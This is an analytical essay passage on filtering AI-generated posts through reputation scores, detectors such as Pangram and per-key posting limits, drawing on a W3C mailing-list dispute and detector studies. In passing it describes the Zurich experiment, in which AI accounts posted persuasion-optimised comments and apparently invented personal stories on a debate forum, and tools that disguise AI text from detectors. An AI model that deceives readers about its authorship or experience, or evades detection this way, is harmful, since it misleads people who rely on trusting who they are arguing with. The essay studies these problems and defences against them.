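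Suppose Ines has signed 200 posts, 180 of them good, and her reputation is the share of good ones, much like Gmail's score for domains. She then lets a chatbot publish 20 posts a day on her blog without reading them, and only five a day are good. Her score takes 16 days to fall from 90% to 50%, during which her readers receive 240 poor posts. A score that counted only her latest 20 posts would drop below 50% within a day. But with that score, five weak posts in a row would also lower an honest author's reputation by about a quarter.

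Both calculations assume that somebody rates every post as soon as it appears. A ranking based on follows responds more slowly, because it doesn't change until people unfollow her.

Identity checks don't help here. Den Hartog (2026), a developer who works on the Brave browser, argued on a mailing list that credentials only turn the problem back into key management, since nobody can stop people from sharing their keys with their AI agents. Juan Casanova, a data scientist at Heriot-Watt University, replied that this matters less if a key's reputation takes time to build and falls when its owner passes on unfiltered AI output. He compared this to how people recognise faces and give less attention to acquaintances who they have learned waste their time. That seems right for a gradual decline, but he doesn't address the weeks between a change in the owner's behaviour and people noticing it.

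### Known people who flood a forum

That discussion was about a flood of AI text on the mailing list of the Credentials Community Group at W3C, the web's standards body. The group's members work on digital credentials and decentralised identifiers. In April 2026 several of them complained that long messages written with AI were making the list impossible to follow. Steve Capell, who works on trade standards at the United Nations, pointed out that such a message takes longer to read than to generate, and feared that most members would unsubscribe.

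Few groups were better placed to fix the problem with signed identities, but everyone already knew who was posting the noise. Nikolaos Fotiou, another member, wrote that it came from "perfectly identifiable individuals" promoting themselves, and that AI tools had just made this easier.

That knowledge did not affect what the list delivered, because a mailing list sends every message to every member in the order it arrives. Den Hartog uses his own email filters to move certain senders' messages to his spam folder, and finds that sufficient. This works for members who already know whom to filter, but newcomers have to read all the messages for a while to find out. In busy threads, the filtered messages also reappear as quotations in other people's replies.

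In the thread *The Slopification of the CCG*, Moses Ma, who runs a startup incubator, argued that nobody stepped in because standards groups prefer including people to excluding them, and because visibility brings influence in such groups. People who already wrote too much could now write far more with no extra effort. A trust graph would let each member quietly lower their ranking without anybody having to throw them out. It would help less with the group's shared work, because members have to agree on a common text and can't each read a different discussion.

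Den Hartog thinks reputation is a good rule of thumb where people meet repeatedly, but on the open web a program can build up reputations for its identities and then exploit them. Some cryptocurrency forums guard against this by letting newcomers post only in certain threads until they earn a reputation, a form of the "dues" Friedman and Resnick described.

### Signs of effort that models imitate

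Readers rarely check a post thoroughly before they like it. They go by signs such as length, structure, a confident tone and a personal story, which used to take effort to produce. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, note that models have weakened a similar sign in science, where readers used to associate complex writing with serious work. On LinkedIn, length explained most of the advantage of AI-written posts, and a model can make a post longer with no extra effort from the user.

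A spammer can also optimise text directly for readers' reactions. For every comment, the Zurich team had models write 16 drafts and another model pick the winner in a knockout tournament. The team trained one version of the system on comments that had earned deltas.

In the worked example, the filter passed 10% of poor posts, whether people or models wrote them. Suppose instead that 40% of models' poor posts are polished enough to pass. Tom then sees 120 poor model-written posts instead of 30, and the good share of his feed falls from 86% to 71%. Models now write 41% of the feed, slightly more than before any filtering, because the ratings behind reputation reward polish.

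Whether reputation fails in this way depends on who does the rating. Someone who tries a repair guide can discover within an hour that it doesn't work, so their rating is worth far more than fifty likes from people scrolling past. Readers of a political opinion may never find out whether it is wrong.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

If quality is all that matters, none of this is a reason to detect model-written text, only to make ratings better at finding good posts. Brander takes roughly this view of signed posts. On the W3C list, Adrian Gropper argued that it would be unfair to restrict his tools if he takes full responsibility for what he posts, and that a bad post should damage his reputation equally whatever he wrote it with. That rule is sensible for repair instructions, and Tom's app could apply it using reputation alone.

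Others care about authorship for its own sake. Chris Best, the chief executive of the newsletter platform Substack, objects to readers unknowingly engaging with something "written by no one" (quoted in Centers, 2026, *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?*). Columbia Journalism Review reports that Best also argued that readers' doubts about whether a text is real harm all writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully. According to Tech Trenches, the writer Freddie deBoer wants the art he enjoys to be made by other people and feels conned when it isn't.

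The two views are closer than they look, because the quality of a text sometimes depends on who wrote it. "I rode this bottom bracket for 4,000 kilometres and it never creaked" is useful only if somebody rode it. The Zurich accounts' stories of abuse persuaded people partly because readers thought they came from experience. Anyone can lie about this, but a person who does risks being found out by people who know them. A model has no experience to report. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, asked after the experiment whether members of r/ChangeMyView could still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they couldn't.

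Readers who want to know whether a person or a model wrote a text need evidence beyond reputation. Authors can supply it through the proofs of human writing covered in the previous section, or a detector can look for it in the text.

### What a detector adds

Pangram, the commercial detector that Visokay and colleagues ran on old web pages, rarely mistakes human writing for AI text. In tests by Nakajima and Mizuno, it flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found it was the only tool in their comparison that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. The Decoder reports that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates in that study were both almost zero on medium and long passages.

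Pangram misses much more model-written text than early results suggest. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite human abstracts and sent Pangram 400 rewrites from each. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model tested. The rate varied widely between models, with no clear link to how new they were. Pangram retired the tested version of its detector at the end of September 2026, so its current rates may be different.

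Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors show why this is hard to fix. One trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The detectors did worst on models whose vocabulary had shifted most from their predecessors'. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the model-written text but wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts.

Detectors also struggle with light editing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of human abstracts that a model had only lightly edited, while tools that disguise AI text cut detection of fully synthetic abstracts to almost nothing. An honest author who asks a model to fix her grammar is therefore more likely to be flagged than a cheat who disguises generated text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports similar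 false flags on reviews that people wrote and a model polished.

In the worked example, reputation left Tom with 120 model-written posts and 300 human ones. If he adds a detector that misses 6.5% of model-written text, the model share of his feed falls from 29% to about 3%. With one that misses 79.8%, it falls only to 24%. The better detector removes 84 good posts along with 28 poor ones, so the good share of his feed rises only from 86% to 90%. It is therefore worth using if Tom wants to read posts written by people, but not if he just wants good posts.

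Signed records make detectors more useful by letting them judge a whole key instead of one post. If a key publishes ten posts by the model that Pangram finds hardest to detect, Pangram has about a 90% chance of flagging at least one, compared with about 0.2% for ten human posts. These figures assume that each miss is independent, which is too optimistic. Pangram missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences, so an author on a difficult subject could evade detection repeatedly.

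The same pooling increases false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found a higher false-positive rate per applicant than per essay, because applicants submit several. An app should look at the share of a key's posts that the detector flags and ignore a single hit. Even then, the app can't distinguish an author who has a model polish every post from one who has it write every post.

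The consequences of a flag vary widely. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to reject 178 submissions to one of its tracks without review in 2026, more than 18% of the total. Substack, by contrast, has let readers scan any new post or comment of more than 100 words with Pangram since 21 July 2026. Only the person who asks sees the result, according to the announcement quoted by Racket News. Writers can also add a "How I make this" statement, and Best told users that Substack isn't against AI assistance, 404 Media reports.

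Critics still called the feature a witch hunt. Centers calls Pangram perhaps the best product of its kind, but argues that the feature treats every writer as a potential fraud and encourages readers to investigate them. deBoer had published a critique of Pangram two days before Substack quoted him in support of the principle. His positions are consistent, since someone can want human writing and still distrust the detector. A private scan does less harm than an automatic penalty, but readers can still post screenshots of the result.

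### Limiting how much each key can post

Volume limits don't require anyone to work out who wrote a text. Ma proposed several for the W3C list. Each person could contribute a limited amount in each cycle of work, with one idea per message. People whose suggestions survived into the final draft would earn a higher limit. He offered these as untested ideas.

If Tom's app shows at most two of Ines's posts a day after she hands her blog to the chatbot, her score would take 160 days to fall to 50% instead of 16. He would still receive 240 poor posts in that time if he did nothing, but at only one or two a day, and he could mute her long before then. A limit therefore works best with a score that changes quickly, such as the one based on her latest 20 posts, which would take about a week to drop below 50% under this limit.

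Posting limits do little about people who use models at an ordinary pace, as most users seem to. Wu and colleagues found that, over nine months, the fifth of LinkedIn authors with the highest AI scores averaged 5.3 posts in the sample, while the fifth with the lowest averaged 3.9. Any limit low enough to affect the first group would affect the second almost as much. Software projects that limit pull requests have the same problem, because someone who sends a bad one typically sends only one.

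A limit per key is also useless if anyone can create unlimited keys. Viktor could spread 20,000 posts a day over 10,000 keys and never exceed two per key. The limit has to apply to keys that are hard to multiply, either because real people follow them or because each one is backed by a personhood credential. The trust graph then restricts how many keys can reach Tom, and the limit restricts how many posts each key can send him.

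Some publishers have good reasons to post a lot from one key. A newspaper may sign fifty reporters' articles with the same key, and a flood-warning service has to publish whenever the river rises. A posting limit at the relay or host would block any of their posts beyond it. A limit in the reader's own app does less harm because it controls only how much of that reader's feed one key can fill, and the reader can lift it for the flood-warning service.
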